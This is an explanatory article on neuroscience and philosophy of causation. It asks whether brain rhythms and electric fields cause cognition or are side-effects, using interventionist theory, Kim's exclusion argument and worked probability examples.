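# Epiphenomenal brain signals: telling the causes of cognition from its side-effects

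## What it means to call a brain signal a side-effect

In neuroscience, a side-effect, or epiphenomenon, is something the brain produces that has no causal effect on what the brain does next. The idea comes up often because the brain gives off many signals that rise and fall with seeing, remembering and deciding. Electrodes on the scalp pick up waves of voltage, electrodes inside the tissue pick up larger ones, and scanners pick up changes in blood oxygen. Any of these signals can closely track a mental process without contributing to it.

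Gamma rhythms are electrical oscillations at roughly 30 to 100 cycles per second (hertz, Hz). Scientific American's *Do Brain Waves Conduct Neural Activity Like a Symphony?* reports that neuroscientists debated, at a packed session of the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting in San Diego, whether gamma is fundamental to the brain's operations or an irrelevant by-product, "like the hum of an electronic amplifier". Wolf Singer, who studies gamma in Frankfurt, thinks that separate populations of neurons can couple by resonating at these frequencies, much as a car's dashboard starts to vibrate along with the motor. Jessica Cardin of Yale, who was sceptical, saw "a lot of beautiful theories without a lot of experimental testing".

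Both camps are still active. Earl Miller's laboratory at MIT holds that slower "beta" rhythms from the deep layers of the cortex regulate gamma in the upper layers, and so control when and where the brain encodes sensory information (outlined in MIT News' *To understand cognition and its dysfunction neuroscientists must learn its rhythms*). *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination* (Besosa, Qin and colleagues, 2026) instead treats gamma as the rhythm that small circuits of excitatory and inhibitory cells produce when they receive input. Its frequency and strength follow from the wiring, the speed of the synapses and the strength of the input, so on this view it cannot also serve as a separately tuned channel for routing messages. This claim is narrower than the amplifier comparison, because a rhythm could be a consequence of how a circuit is built and still affect when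 the next cells fire.

The usual image for a side-effect is a locomotive's steam-whistle, which the English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley used in an 1874 address in Belfast, published as *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*. He argued that an animal's consciousness is a by-product of its bodily machinery and has no more power to change how that machinery works than the whistle has over the locomotive. Later in the text, he extended the argument to people. The word "epiphenomenon" came from medicine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism*, late nineteenth-century doctors used it for a symptom that accompanies a disease without contributing to it.

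The steam whistle in Huxley's analogy does affect the engine slightly, because it vents steam that could have pushed the pistons. This doesn't undermine Huxley's point, but it matters for brains, where almost all physical events have some effect on their neighbours. Anyone who calls a brain rhythm a side-effect should therefore say which outcome it doesn't affect, and how small an effect would count as none. For example, a rhythm might shift a cell's voltage slightly but make no difference to what the animal remembers.

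### What the instruments pick up

Neurons signal to one another with spikes, or action potentials, which are brief, all-or-nothing electrical impulses. Inside the cell, a spike changes the voltage by tens of millivolts. *Revealing neuronal function through microelectrode array recordings* reports that an electrode just outside the cell picks up only tens to hundreds of microvolts, for less than two milliseconds.

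A spike that reaches a synapse, the junction with another neuron, releases a chemical that opens channels in the receiving cell. *The origin of extracellular fields and currents* (Buzsáki, Anastassiou and Koch, 2012) describes how the resulting currents produce a voltage outside the cell. At an excitatory synapse, positive ions flow into the cell, which makes that spot a "sink" of current in the surrounding fluid. Charge has to balance, so current flows back out elsewhere along the same cell, at a "source", and the two together form a dipole. The voltages from all the currents in the brain add up at every point in the fluid, and the sum, measured against a reference point, is the extracellular potential *V*. The electric field is its slope in space, **E** = −∇*V*, in volts per metre. The contribution of a single pole to *V* falls with distance *r* as 1/*r*, while that of a dipole falls faster,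 as 1/*r*², because its two ends nearly cancel.

The local field potential, or LFP, is the slowly varying part of this voltage, which an electrode records between neurons inside the brain. Spikes involve stronger currents across the membrane, but synaptic currents usually dominate the LFP because they are slow enough to overlap and add up. Spikes overlap less because neighbouring neurons rarely fire within the same two milliseconds. When many do fire together, their spikes show up in the faster part of the LFP.

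The electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltage at the scalp, after the skull and other tissue have weakened and blurred the signal. The signal comes mostly from the pyramidal cells of the cortex, which lie parallel, so their dipoles reinforce each other. Each scalp electrode sums activity across at least 10 square centimetres of cortex, and Buzsáki and colleagues note that under most conditions the EEG has little discernible relation to the firing of individual neurons. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) detects the magnetic field of the same activity from outside the head, with less distortion from the tissue.

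A simulation by Halnes, Ness and colleagues, in *Electric Brain Signals*, shows how little one cell contributes to these signals. They modelled a single pyramidal neuron for 200 milliseconds while it received synaptic input and fired. An electrode beside the cell would record a spike of around 100 microvolts. The cell contributed about half a microvolt to the LFP, about a tenth of a nanovolt to the EEG (roughly a million times less than the spike), and about 0.005 femtotesla to the MEG. Real MEG signals range from about 10 to 1,000 femtotesla, so even a weak one needs the equivalent of some two thousand such neurons acting in step.

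Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, by tracking blood oxygenation (the "BOLD" signal) rather than electricity. It relies on active neurons drawing in more blood, but the signal may not always change as expected. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) reports that in about 40% of the small volumes of brain where the signal changed during a task, oxygen consumption moved in the opposite direction. That figure is shaky because the estimates of oxygen use vary widely between participants. The variation is so large that, in a comparison of mental arithmetic with a control task, about three-quarters of those volumes show no statistically reliable change in consumption in either direction. Where the direction is clear, increases in the BOLD signal nearly always accompany increases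 in oxygen use, but decreases remain hard to interpret.

### Processes and measurements

Asking whether "the LFP" or "the EEG" influences thought conflates processes in the brain with measurements of them. *Decoupling Measurements and Processes*, a 2024 preprint by van Bree, Levenstein and colleagues that *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published in 2025 as *Processes and measurements*, distinguishes the two. A process is a physical event in the brain, such as ions crossing a membrane, a spike travelling down an axon or an electric field changing strength, and only processes can cause anything in the brain. A measurement is the recorded trace of such an event.

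Their most convincing illustration is the reference electrode. Every field potential is a difference in voltage between two places, so moving the reference changes the recorded wave without changing the brain. The same point undermines the common framing of the debate as spikes versus LFPs. Both usually come from one electrode. Researchers filter the voltage to keep the frequencies below about 1,000 Hz and call that the LFP, then filter the original voltage again to keep roughly 300 to 3,000 Hz and look there for spikes. Taken literally, asking which of the two drives behaviour means comparing two filtered copies of one recording.

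The LFP, as a trace, has no causal effect on the brain, and no experiment is needed to show this. Neurofeedback is a partial exception, because people who watch their own brain waves on a screen can be affected by the trace, but through their eyes. It is still an open question whether the processes behind the trace do anything. One candidate is the electric field itself, which might slightly change the voltage of nearby neurons without any synapse, an influence known as ephaptic coupling. Van Bree and colleagues tentatively conclude that it does. Another candidate is the rhythmic activity of the cells that produce the field. The claim that alpha oscillations (around 10 Hz) underpin attention could be about either the field or the rhythmic activity. These two versions of the claim call for different experiments, and one could easily be true and the other false.

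The word "oscillation" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the recorded trace or the underlying process. Van Bree and colleagues list several things that "theta" may refer to, including a peak between 4 and 8 Hz in a recording, a fluctuating field that arises in the hippocampus, a field that has spread there from another structure, and the circuitry that generates the field. A recording can also be rhythmic without a rhythm-generating mechanism. When someone hears a steady series of tones, each tone evokes its own brief response, and together these responses look like an oscillation at the rate of the tones. A true oscillator has its own frequency and should continue for a cycle or more after the tones stop.

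This distinction weakens arguments on both sides. *A Causal Formulation of Spike-Wave Duality* (Jalaldoust and Zabeh, 2025) sets out the reasons people give for thinking that brain waves have no causal role. One is that field recordings are spatially coarse, combining signals from large populations of cells, which casts doubt on whether waves could interact precisely with single neurons. But the coarseness is primarily a property of the electrode. The field at a given cell's membrane has a particular strength and direction, however coarsely a distant electrode samples it. A coarse recording is therefore poor evidence about whether the field can interact precisely with single neurons.

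### Informative without being a cause

Van Bree and colleagues draw a second distinction, between being informative and being a cause. One thing is informative about another if knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second. It is a cause if changing it from outside could change the second. The standard example of something informative but not a cause is the barometer, which also appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999). A falling barometer regularly precedes a storm but does not help cause it, so holding the needle up would not prevent the rain.

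Gamma rhythms may be a sign of psychiatric illness without causing the trouble with thinking that comes with it. Vikaas Sohal, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco, told Scientific American that gamma is clearly disturbed in several conditions, most commonly schizophrenia and autism, but acknowledged that nobody had yet established whether the disturbance causes any of the trouble with thinking. If a fault in certain inhibitory cells impaired thought and separately distorted gamma, without the distortion itself affecting thought, clinicians could still use the distorted rhythm to help identify patients or sort them into subtypes, and its lack of effect on thought would not make it a worse test.

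The review *Do cortical gamma oscillations promote or suppress perception?* mentions the hope that detecting abnormal gamma could help with diagnosis and that correcting it could help patients. Diagnosis requires only a reliable association, but for treatment to work, gamma, or something that changes along with it when a doctor intervenes, must be part of what has gone wrong. Even a successful treatment would leave doubt about whether the rhythm mattered because, as Cardin cautioned, strong stimulation may simply shut down a malfunctioning circuit without the rhythm playing any part.

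The use of brain signals in anaesthesia can lead to the same mistake. Doctors use field potentials during surgery to track how deeply a patient is under, and Jalaldoust and Zabeh include this among the evidence that brain waves are functionally relevant. It is good evidence that the waves are informative, but a monitor would work just as well if they were only a side-effect, provided they changed reliably with the state of the brain. Their own conclusion that "decoding success does not establish mechanism" applies here too.

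A single neuron's spikes affect the cells it connects to but produce almost no signal at the scalp. A weak or missing signal therefore doesn't prove that the underlying process is unimportant.

### The philosophers' epiphenomenalism

Huxley's whistle stood for consciousness, and philosophers still use "epiphenomenalism" for a view close to his, on which physical events in the brain cause mental events but mental events have no physical effects. When someone burns a hand, for example, a brain event *P*₁ causes both the pain *M* and the next brain event *P*₂, which moves the hand. The pain always comes before the movement but contributes nothing to it. The main reason for holding this view is the premise that every physical event with a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. If experience is something over and above the physical, it then seems to have nothing physical left to cause.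 Many philosophers reply that a pain is itself a physical event, and so can have physical effects like any other.

The neuroscientists' dispute concerns two physical things, a rhythm or field and the activity of neurons, and instruments can measure both. Huxley, by contrast, relied partly on a frog that could still hop and swim after part of its brain was removed. His argument worked only if the frog was unconscious, which he had to assume.

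Either view can be true without the other. If gamma turns out to have no effects, pain might still cause the hand to move, for instance if pain is identical with some pattern of spikes. If gamma turns out to be indispensable to memory, Huxley could still keep his view, because he held that changes in the brain cause behaviour, and a gamma rhythm is a change in the brain. Whether the accompanying experience has any effect of its own would remain an open question. Linking the two questions takes an extra premise, such as the proposal that consciousness is the brain's electric field. If that proposal is true and the field has no effects, then consciousness has no effects either.

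One distinction from the philosophical literature does apply to brain rhythms. An event can be a cause even if one of its properties makes no difference to the effect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a soprano who sings the word "freedom" on a high C and shatters a window. The pitch and loudness of her singing broke the glass, and the meaning of the word played no part. Similarly, spikes that arrive in a gamma rhythm affect the cells that receive them, but sceptics doubt that the rhythm matters, since the same spikes might have had the same effect in a less regular order. The researchers whom Scientific American interviewed agreed that this is hard to test because changing the waves also changes the timing of the spikes, and nobody yet had a tool that could alter the two independently in chosen neurons.

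## Stating the causal claim so that an experiment could refute it

The claims "gamma helps an animal attend" and "gamma is a side-effect" are both compatible with almost any recording, because neither specifies a result that would count against it. They become testable when restated as predictions about whether attention would change if someone altered the gamma rhythm without disturbing anything else that affects attention.

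Philosophers call this reading of causal claims interventionism. Its best-known versions come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* compares them. Both versions specify which outside changes to a variable can show what it causes. The change doesn't have to be deliberate, so a natural accident can work as well as an electrode if it has the right causal history.

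Other philosophers hold that one event causes another only if a continuous physical process connects them and carries energy or momentum between them. This account fits colliding billiard balls better than it fits brains, where cells often act by falling silent. For example, output neurons of the basal ganglia inhibit their targets by firing steadily, and a movement can start when they pause. The pause transmits nothing, but it changes what the target cells do, so interventionists count it as a cause, just as they count a gardener's failure to water a plant as a cause of its death. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects that interventionists let one mark of causation, usefulness for control, override all the others. Her objection may be fair for causation in general, but the dispute over brain rhythms is about whether changing the rhythm would change anything else.

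### Setting a variable instead of watching it

Pearl describes a system with a set of equations, one for each variable. The equation for a wave *W* might be *W* = *f*(*S*, *U*), where *S* stands for spikes and *U* for everything the model leaves out. An intervention, written do(*W* = *w*), replaces that equation with *W* = *w* and leaves the others unchanged. On a causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect, this removes the arrows that point into *W* and keeps those that point out.

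The probability of a behaviour *B* on trials where the wave happened to have the value *w* is written P(*B* | *W* = *w*). The probability of *B* when someone sets the wave to *w* is written P(*B*; do(*W* = *w*)). Granger causality, a statistical test of whether one signal's past improves prediction of another, relies on observing signals rather than setting them.

Pearl's operation is an idealisation, and real equipment may fall short of it. Woodward therefore lists conditions that a device *I* must meet before a change in the wave can reveal anything about behaviour:

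1. *I* alone determines the wave, so that the wave's usual causes no longer do.
2. *I* does not affect behaviour by a route that misses the wave.
3. Nothing that causes *I* affects behaviour by such a route either.
4. *I* leaves all other causes of behaviour as they were, apart from those that lie between the device, the wave and the behaviour.

A drug trial breaks condition 2 if taking the pill raises patients' hopes and the hope helps them recover. An experimenter who sets a barometer's needle to match the air pressure breaks condition 3, and the needle still predicts storms even though the experimenter is moving it. The same mistake occurs in a laboratory if the apparatus stimulates only when the animal looks attentive. Choosing the trials at random prevents this mistake, but it doesn't help if the animal can feel the stimulation.

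All four conditions are themselves causal, so nobody can use them to explain causation to someone who has no idea of it. They also require a researcher to know a good deal about what the stimulator does before learning what the wave does. But the test isn't circular, because the researcher doesn't have to know already whether the wave affects behaviour.

A causal claim remains meaningful even when nobody can carry out the intervention. The moon's gravity causes the tides, although any process that shifted the moon might also disturb the sea directly. Physicists can still calculate how the tides would change if only the moon's pull changed. Neuroscientists have no comparably reliable theory of how memory would change if only gamma changed, so the claim about gamma is meaningful but needs an experiment.

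### Graphs for a wave and a behaviour

Jalaldoust and Zabeh present the dispute as a debate between two imaginary neuroscientists, Earl, who believes that waves matter, and John, who doesn't. Earl has found that waves and behaviour are correlated. Any of three simple causal graphs would explain this correlation.

| Graph | Meaning | Does setting *W* change *B*? |
|---|---|---|
| *W* ← *U* → *B* | A hidden state, such as alertness, drives both (confounded wave) | No |
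| *W* ← *S* → *B* | Spikes drive both (by-product of spikes) | No |
| *W* → *S* → *B* | The wave changes spikes, which change behaviour | Yes |

The lower two rows are particularly hard to tell apart. In both, the wave predicts behaviour but adds nothing to the prediction once a researcher knows the spikes. If the recording contains only *W*, *S* and *B*, with no information about their order in time, any pattern of correlations that fits one graph also fits the other. The graphs differ only in what would happen if someone set the wave.

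Waves improve predictions of behaviour even after accounting for the recorded spikes. Jalaldoust and Zabeh point out that this rules out the plain by-product graph, with the recorded spikes as *S*, but it doesn't rule out John's position. A full graph would need millions of neurons and a probe records only a small share of them, so the wave may roughly reflect the activity of the neurons that the probe missed. Adding a hidden common cause to the by-product graph makes it fit the data again, and in the new graph the wave still has no effect on behaviour.

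### A worked example

Suppose an animal does 1,000 trials of a visual task. On half of them it is in an alert state that the researchers can't see. A strong wave occurs on 90% of the alert trials and 10% of the others. The animal answers correctly on 90% of the alert trials and 50% of the others, and in both states its accuracy is the same with or without the wave.

The researchers sort the trials by whether the wave was strong. Of the 500 trials with a strong wave, 450 are alert trials, with 405 correct answers, and 50 are non-alert trials, with 25 correct answers. Accuracy is 430 out of 500, or 86%. Of the 500 trials without a strong wave, 50 are alert trials, with 45 correct answers, and 450 are non-alert trials, with 225 correct answers. Accuracy is 270 out of 500, or 54%, which is a large difference of 32 points.

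Now the researchers switch the strong wave on in every trial. The animal is still alert half the time, so it gets 450 answers right when alert and 250 when not, for an accuracy of 70%. Switching the wave off in every trial also gives 70%, so the wave has no effect on accuracy.

The two calculations differ only in how they weight the alert state *A*:

P(*B* | *W* = *w*) = Σₐ P(*B* | *w*, *a*) P(*a* | *w*)

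P(*B*; do(*W* = *w*)) = Σₐ P(*B* | *w*, *a*) P(*a*)

In recordings, alertness is more common when the wave is strong, but when researchers set the wave themselves, alertness stays at its ordinary rate of one half. If they could measure alertness, and if it were the only common cause, they could work out the second line from recordings alone.

In a second version of the example, the wave helps a little. A strong wave raises accuracy from 80% to 90% on alert trials and from 40% to 50% on the rest. Accuracy is again 86% with the wave and 44% without it, so the observed gap is 42 points. When an experimenter sets the wave, accuracy is 70% with it on and 60% with it off. The wave therefore causes 10 of the 42 points, and alertness accounts for the other 32. A researcher who took the observed gap as the wave's effect would be right that the wave matters but would overstate its effect more than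 fourfold.

Jalaldoust and Zabeh propose to compare behaviour under a set wave, P(*B*; do(*W*)), with behaviour in the undisturbed animal, P(*B*). Comparing two set values of the wave is better. When the wave helps by 10 points, the undisturbed animal scores 65%. Setting the wave on raises this to 70%, which is only half the effect, because the strong wave was already present on half the trials. If the researchers instead set the wave on or off by coin toss and pooled all the trials, the animal would still average 65%, and they might conclude that the wave did nothing. Comparing the trials set on with those set off would show the full 10-point effect.

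An animal with a stimulator running differs from an undisturbed one in several ways besides its brain waves, since it may feel the current or hear the equipment. Running the stimulator in both conditions and varying only the value of the wave also cancels out many of these differences.

Averages can still mislead. Suppose an animal is alert on half the trials, and a strong wave raises its accuracy from 80% to 90% when it is alert but lowers it from 50% to 40% when it isn't. Average accuracy is 65% with the wave on or off, although the wave changes the animal's chances on every trial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly defines a causal effect as the difference in outcome between setting the cause to one value and setting it to another, *in stated background circumstances*. A claim about a brain wave should therefore state the two values and the animal's condition, as well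 as the outcome and the smallest effect that counts. An experiment could refute the claim "In alert monkeys, doubling the strength of gamma raises accuracy by at least five points" by precisely estimating the gain at one point, but not by producing a noisy result that merely failed to reach significance.

### Effects that pass through spikes

Jalaldoust and Zabeh also give a formal definition of a side-effect. A set of variables *Z* is epiphenomenal to an outcome *Y*, given predictors *X*, if

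P(*Y* | *X*; do(*Z*)) = P(*Y* | *X*).

This means that once the predictors are known, setting *Z* does not change the probabilities of the outcome. With no predictors, the test compares outcomes when the wave is set with outcomes in an undisturbed animal. Problems arise when *X* includes spikes that the wave influences.

Suppose a wave affects behaviour only by making a group of cells fire. The cells fire on 80% of trials with the wave and 20% without it. The animal is right 90% of the time when they fire and 50% when they don't, and nothing else connects the wave with the answer. Switching the wave on gives 82% accuracy and switching it off gives 58%, so the wave raises accuracy by 24 percentage points. But on trials when the cells fired, accuracy is 90% whether the wave was on or off, so a researcher who has recorded the cells must, by the definition, call the wave epiphenomenal given those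 spikes.

Jalaldoust and Zabeh warn against dismissing a wave merely because recorded spikes carry all its influence, but their warning covers only the case where some common cause of the wave and behaviour is unrecorded. If the recording includes the common causes as well as the intermediate spikes, the equality holds and the wave counts as epiphenomenal. A better recording could therefore change the wave's status without any change in the brain.

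The definition can also make the opposite error, ruling that a wave isn't epiphenomenal when it has no effect on accuracy. In the earlier example, alertness drives both the wave and the animal's accuracy, and the wave doesn't affect accuracy. Suppose the researchers also record cells that the wave excites but that play no part in the answer, and that these cells fire on 80% of trials with the wave and 20% without. In the undisturbed animal, accuracy on trials when the cells fire is about 80%, because their firing is evidence that the wave was strong and therefore that the animal was alert. When researchers set the wave, the cells' firing is no longer evidence of alertness, and accuracy on those trials is 70%. The two sides of the equation differ, so under the definition the wave isn't epiphenomenal given these cells, even though no setting of it would change the animal's accuracy.

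The formula tests whether *X* is enough to predict *Y* even after someone interferes with *Z*. This helps in deciding which variables a model can drop, but it is a poor definition of a side-effect. By that definition, spikes in the visual cortex would be epiphenomenal to a button press, given a full recording of everything between the cortex and the finger.

The better standard is the total effect, which is the whole change in the outcome, by every route, when an experimenter sets the variable. The direct effect is the change that remains when separate interventions hold all the other variables in the model fixed, including any that lie between cause and outcome. For a brain wave or field, the direct effect on behaviour is close to useless as a test. Because muscles contract when motor neurons fire, no field could change what an animal did if every spike in its nervous system were held fixed.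 The result would favour the sceptic whether or not fields normally influence spikes. The chemicals released at synapses would fail the same test, since they too move the body by way of later spikes.

A total effect can nevertheless be zero because two influences cancel. A field might push a cell towards firing while also exciting inhibitory neighbours that hold it back equally. The field would have no total effect on that cell's firing, and the separate influences would appear only if someone kept the neighbours' activity constant. The field could still have a total effect on the neighbours, which is another reason to state which outcome the claim is about.

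### Whether anything can change the field but not the neurons

So far we have treated the wave and the spikes as separate things that an experimenter could in principle set one at a time. A sceptic may object that they aren't separate, because neurons make the field and a rhythm is just neurons being active in a certain pattern. If the neurons stay the same, so do the rhythm and the field, so there seems to be no experiment that could change the wave and the spikes separately.

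The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed the best-known argument of this type, the exclusion argument, against the idea that mental properties have effects of their own. It can be adapted to any large-scale property *M* that depends on small-scale physical events *P*:

1. *M* is not identical with *P*, but *M* can't change unless *P* changes. Philosophers say that *M* "supervenes" on *P*.
2. *P* is sufficient to cause the next physical event, *P*\*.
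3. Events don't routinely have two separate sufficient causes.
4. So *P* causes *P*\*, and *M* has nothing left to do.

Some events have two sufficient causes, as when two bullets strike at once. According to *Experiments on Causal Exclusion*, Kim allowed for such cases but held that they need two independent causes, and a property isn't independent of the events that underlie it. Baumgartner's *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* quotes Kim as saying that "there is only one causal process here". For a brain rhythm, *M* would be the rhythm, *P* the activity of individual cells and *P*\* the spikes that follow.

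Baumgartner argues that interventionism makes the problem worse, even though it seems to offer a way out by requiring only that changing *M* would change *P*\*. In Woodward's original theory, an intervention on *M* must not affect the outcome by a route that bypasses *M*, and it must be possible to hold the other variables fixed. But nobody can change *M* without changing *P*, and *P* has its own influence on *P*\*. Such an intervention on *M* is therefore impossible, so by the theory's own standard *M* causes nothing. Baumgartner's argument is stronger than Kim's because it requires only that *P* be a cause of *P*\*, not a sufficient one.

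Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replied that such arguments hold the wrong things fixed. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, develops this reply by arguing that an intervention on a large-scale variable also changes the small-scale events that realise it, in some way that fits the new value, and that those events are not a confounder. This seems right. Alertness was a confounder in the worked example because it could vary while the wave stayed the same, and could affect accuracy without the wave. The molecules of a gas do not confound the effects of its temperature in this way, because to heat the gas is to change how its molecules move.

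Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, think the problem remains even under a looser notion of intervention. They propose weakening the first premise, so that the physical state fixes the mental one only with a certain probability. Whether or not this works for minds, it would help little with an electric field, because the currents and charges in and around the tissue determine the field exactly.

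An electric field doesn't need that defence. Kim's argument treats a large-scale property and the physical events beneath it as competing causes of the same effect, but a field is itself a physical quantity that pushes on ions. When one neuron influences another by ephaptic coupling, the field is a step in the causal chain between them rather than a competing cause.

### Telling a legitimate intervention from a clumsy one

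Two variables can be cause and effect only if they are distinct enough. Saying "hello" loudly, for example, doesn't cause a person to say "hello". In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward proposes a test for distinctness that he calls independent fixability. Two variables pass if separate interventions could combine every value of one with every value of the other. The "hello" pair fails because nobody can say "hello" loudly without saying "hello".

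His main example of a pair that passes is the voltage across a single neuron's membrane and the ion channels in that membrane. The voltage is a property of the whole membrane, and the channels are parts of it. The voltage affects how readily the channels conduct, and the currents through the channels change the voltage. In the experiments behind their model of the action potential, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used a voltage clamp, which holds the voltage at whatever level the experimenter chooses. The clamp stops the channels from changing the voltage while still letting the voltage affect the channels. The channels responded as the model predicted. Other interventions alter the channels while the clamp holds the voltage steady.

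A property of a whole can affect its parts, and even when the influence runs both ways, an experiment can test one direction at a time. In the loop between spikes and fields, spikes produce a field, the field shifts spikes a moment later, and those spikes produce the next field.

The test gives different results for a rhythm and for a field. If "rhythm" means the pattern formed by all of a population's spikes, it can't change while every spike time stays fixed, so it makes no sense to ask what effect the rhythm has with the spikes held constant. We can still ask what happens when the same cells fire equally often but less regularly, because spike count and regularity can vary separately, at least within limits.

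An experimenter who tries to change only the regularity of a rhythm will usually change other things too. A drug that abolishes gamma, for example, may also change how much the cells fire, and that alone may impair memory. Philosophers call such interventions "fat-handed". *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) uses the idea to explain how wholes and parts can appear to act on each other when they don't. On this account, manipulating a whole mechanism also manipulates some of its parts, so the change in those parts doesn't have to be explained as an effect of the whole.

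Woodward requires a large-scale cause to have the same effect no matter which small-scale events underlie the cause. For example, a gas at a given temperature and fixed volume exerts the same pressure for almost any arrangement of its molecules. Researchers could apply this test to the gamma rhythm by strengthening it in two ways, once by driving inhibitory cells and once by increasing the input to the circuit. If memory improves by the same amount both times, the rhythm is a good candidate for the cause. If memory improves only when the input rises, the strength of gamma is the wrong variable, and the benefit comes from some other effect of the extra input.

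A cleaner option for a field is to alter only the field that reaches one target cell. Call the spikes of the other neurons *S*, the field at the target's membrane *F*, and the target's next spikes *T*. The other neurons influence the target through synapses, *S* → *T*, and perhaps through the field, *S* → *F* → *T*. An outside current can add to *F* or cancel part of it while the other neurons fire as before and the synapses deliver the same input. Comparing *T* at two set values of *F* then gives the field's total effect on the target. Because the neurons that make the field stay the same, the experiment the sceptic considered impossible can be done for one cell at a time.

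Intervening on *F* alone is still difficult. A current that reaches the target usually reaches its neighbours too, which may then fire differently and change the target's synaptic input. That would break Woodward's condition 2, because the current would be affecting the target by a route that bypasses *F*. Experimenters can look for a response before the altered input has time to arrive, or block the synapses. Slice experiments that alter the field in living tissue come closest to this ideal.

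It also matters whether the current adds to the brain's own field or replaces it. An added current leaves the neurons' contribution in place and adds independent variation, which philosophers call a "soft" intervention. This can show that the target responds to a field of that size. But van Bree and colleagues caution that an external field also disturbs the tissue's natural activity, so the response may not match what the cell does when left alone. To measure what the brain's own field contributes, experimenters would have to cancel that field at the cell while leaving the synapses working normally.

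## What recordings can and cannot show

Clean interventions on a field or a rhythm are hard to arrange, so most of the evidence about brain waves comes from recording them while an animal or a person does a task. The causal hierarchy theorem shows that recording more data cannot by itself make up for the missing experiments.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove the theorem for the kind of system that Pearl's equations describe. They sort questions about such a system into three layers. The lowest covers what a passive observer sees, such as how often an animal answers correctly when a wave is strong. The middle covers what would happen if someone set the wave's strength. The top covers what would have happened under different conditions, such as whether a patient who died after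 a treatment would have lived without it. According to the theorem, complete knowledge of one layer almost never settles the questions in the layer above. Exceptions exist, but a system drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution has zero probability of being one.

Recordings alone never determine the effects of every intervention, because at least two causal systems that respond differently to some intervention could have produced the same probabilities. The proof shows how to build a second system from the first. If one recorded variable affects another in the first system, the second has a single hidden variable that drives all the recorded variables, so setting any one of them changes none of the others. If no recorded variable affects another, the second system adds an influence that doesn't change the recorded probabilities.

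A brain wave that is uncorrelated with accuracy could still affect it, as an example with two fair coins shows. In one system, the first coin decides whether a patient gets a treatment and the second decides whether the patient recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In a second system, patients get the treatment when the coins match. They recover with or without the treatment if the first coin lands heads. The treatment would also cure patients whose first coin lands tails and second lands heads, but they never get it because their coins don't match. In both systems, a quarter of patients fall into each combination of treatment and recovery, so the two are uncorrelated. But if a doctor treats everyone, half recover in the first system and three-quarters in the second.

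*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) sums up this part of the theorem as "correlation never implies causation absent assumptions". *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much causal information is missing from passive data. In one family of systems with *n* variables, a fixed-length description can answer every question about passive data, but answering every question about interventions takes a number of bits that grows as *n*². Even unlimited observation doesn't supply the missing information.

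The theorem leaves room for causal conclusions from recordings. Bareinboim and colleagues devote much of their work to cases where passive data and partial knowledge of the causal graph are enough. In the earlier example of the alert animal, the knowledge needed was that alertness was the only common cause. Under the theorem, such conclusions always depend on some assumption, and a reader can ask what it was and whether it is believable.

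### What recordings can settle

Recordings can eliminate some causal graphs. Suppose a researcher records a rhythm and the activity in two regions, *A* and *B*. If *A* and *B* each drive the rhythm and have no other connection, they are uncorrelated overall, but they are correlated among trials with an equally strong rhythm, because a strong rhythm when *A* was quiet suggests that *B* was active. If instead *A* drives the rhythm and the rhythm drives *B*, then *A* and *B* are correlated overall, but not among trials with an equally strong rhythm. A correlation between *A* and *B* in the full data therefore rules out the graph in which they are independent causes of the rhythm. The recordings can't show which way a chain runs, though. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two chains that run in opposite directions and yield exactly the same probabilities.

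Passive data can also put limits on the size of an effect. In the earlier example, 430 of the 500 trials with a strong wave had correct answers, as did 270 of the other 500. If an experimenter had switched the wave on in every trial, the 430 answers would still have been correct, and anywhere from none to all of the other 500 might have been. Accuracy would therefore have been between 43% and 93%. By the same reasoning, accuracy with the wave off in every trial would have been between 27% and 77%. The effect of the wave could be anything from a loss of 34 percentage points to a gain of 66. A range calculated this way always spans 100 points and includes zero, so it can never show that a wave affects accuracy.

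The range narrows if we assume that strong waves tend to occur on trials when the animal would have done at least as well as usual, with or without the wave. The wave could then contribute at most the observed gap of 32 points. Under the same assumption, a researcher who found a gap of two points could reject a claim of a large benefit without stimulating the brain.

Sometimes nature supplies something close to an experiment. Marinescu, Lawlor and Kording (2018), in *Quasi-experimental causality in neuroscience and behavioural research*, describe methods that economists use when they can't randomise, and how neuroscientists could adapt them. One is the instrumental variable. *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* explains it with one neuron's activity *X*, another's activity *Y*, and the model *Y* = *βX* + *U*, where *U* is the influence of the rest of the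 brain. Ordinary regression gets *β* wrong because the rest of the brain also drives *X*. An instrument *Z* is something measurable that affects *X* directly, reaches *Y* only through *X*, and is unrelated to *U*. The effect is then

*β* = Cov(*Z*, *Y*) / Cov(*Z*, *X*).

If a random event gives the first neuron two extra spikes on average and the second neuron one, each spike in the first causes half a spike in the second.

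Another method uses the neuron's firing threshold. A neuron fires when its input crosses this threshold, and inputs just below it hardly differ from inputs just above it. *Neural spiking for causal inference and learning* argues that whether the neuron fires is effectively random within this narrow band, so the difference in reward between trials with and without a spike measures the spike's effect on reward.

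Both methods suit single neurons better than rhythms. A rhythm usually strengthens gradually as its input grows, so there is no sharp threshold to use. A natural instrument would have to affect behaviour only by changing the rhythm, but the obvious candidates, such as spontaneous shifts in arousal, affect almost everything.

### Decoding

Many claims about brain waves rely on decoding, in which researchers train a classifier to guess from a signal what an animal saw, remembers or is about to choose. If the classifier beats chance on trials it wasn't trained on, the signal is informative. But the brain uses the signal only if some cells respond to it and their response affects behaviour.

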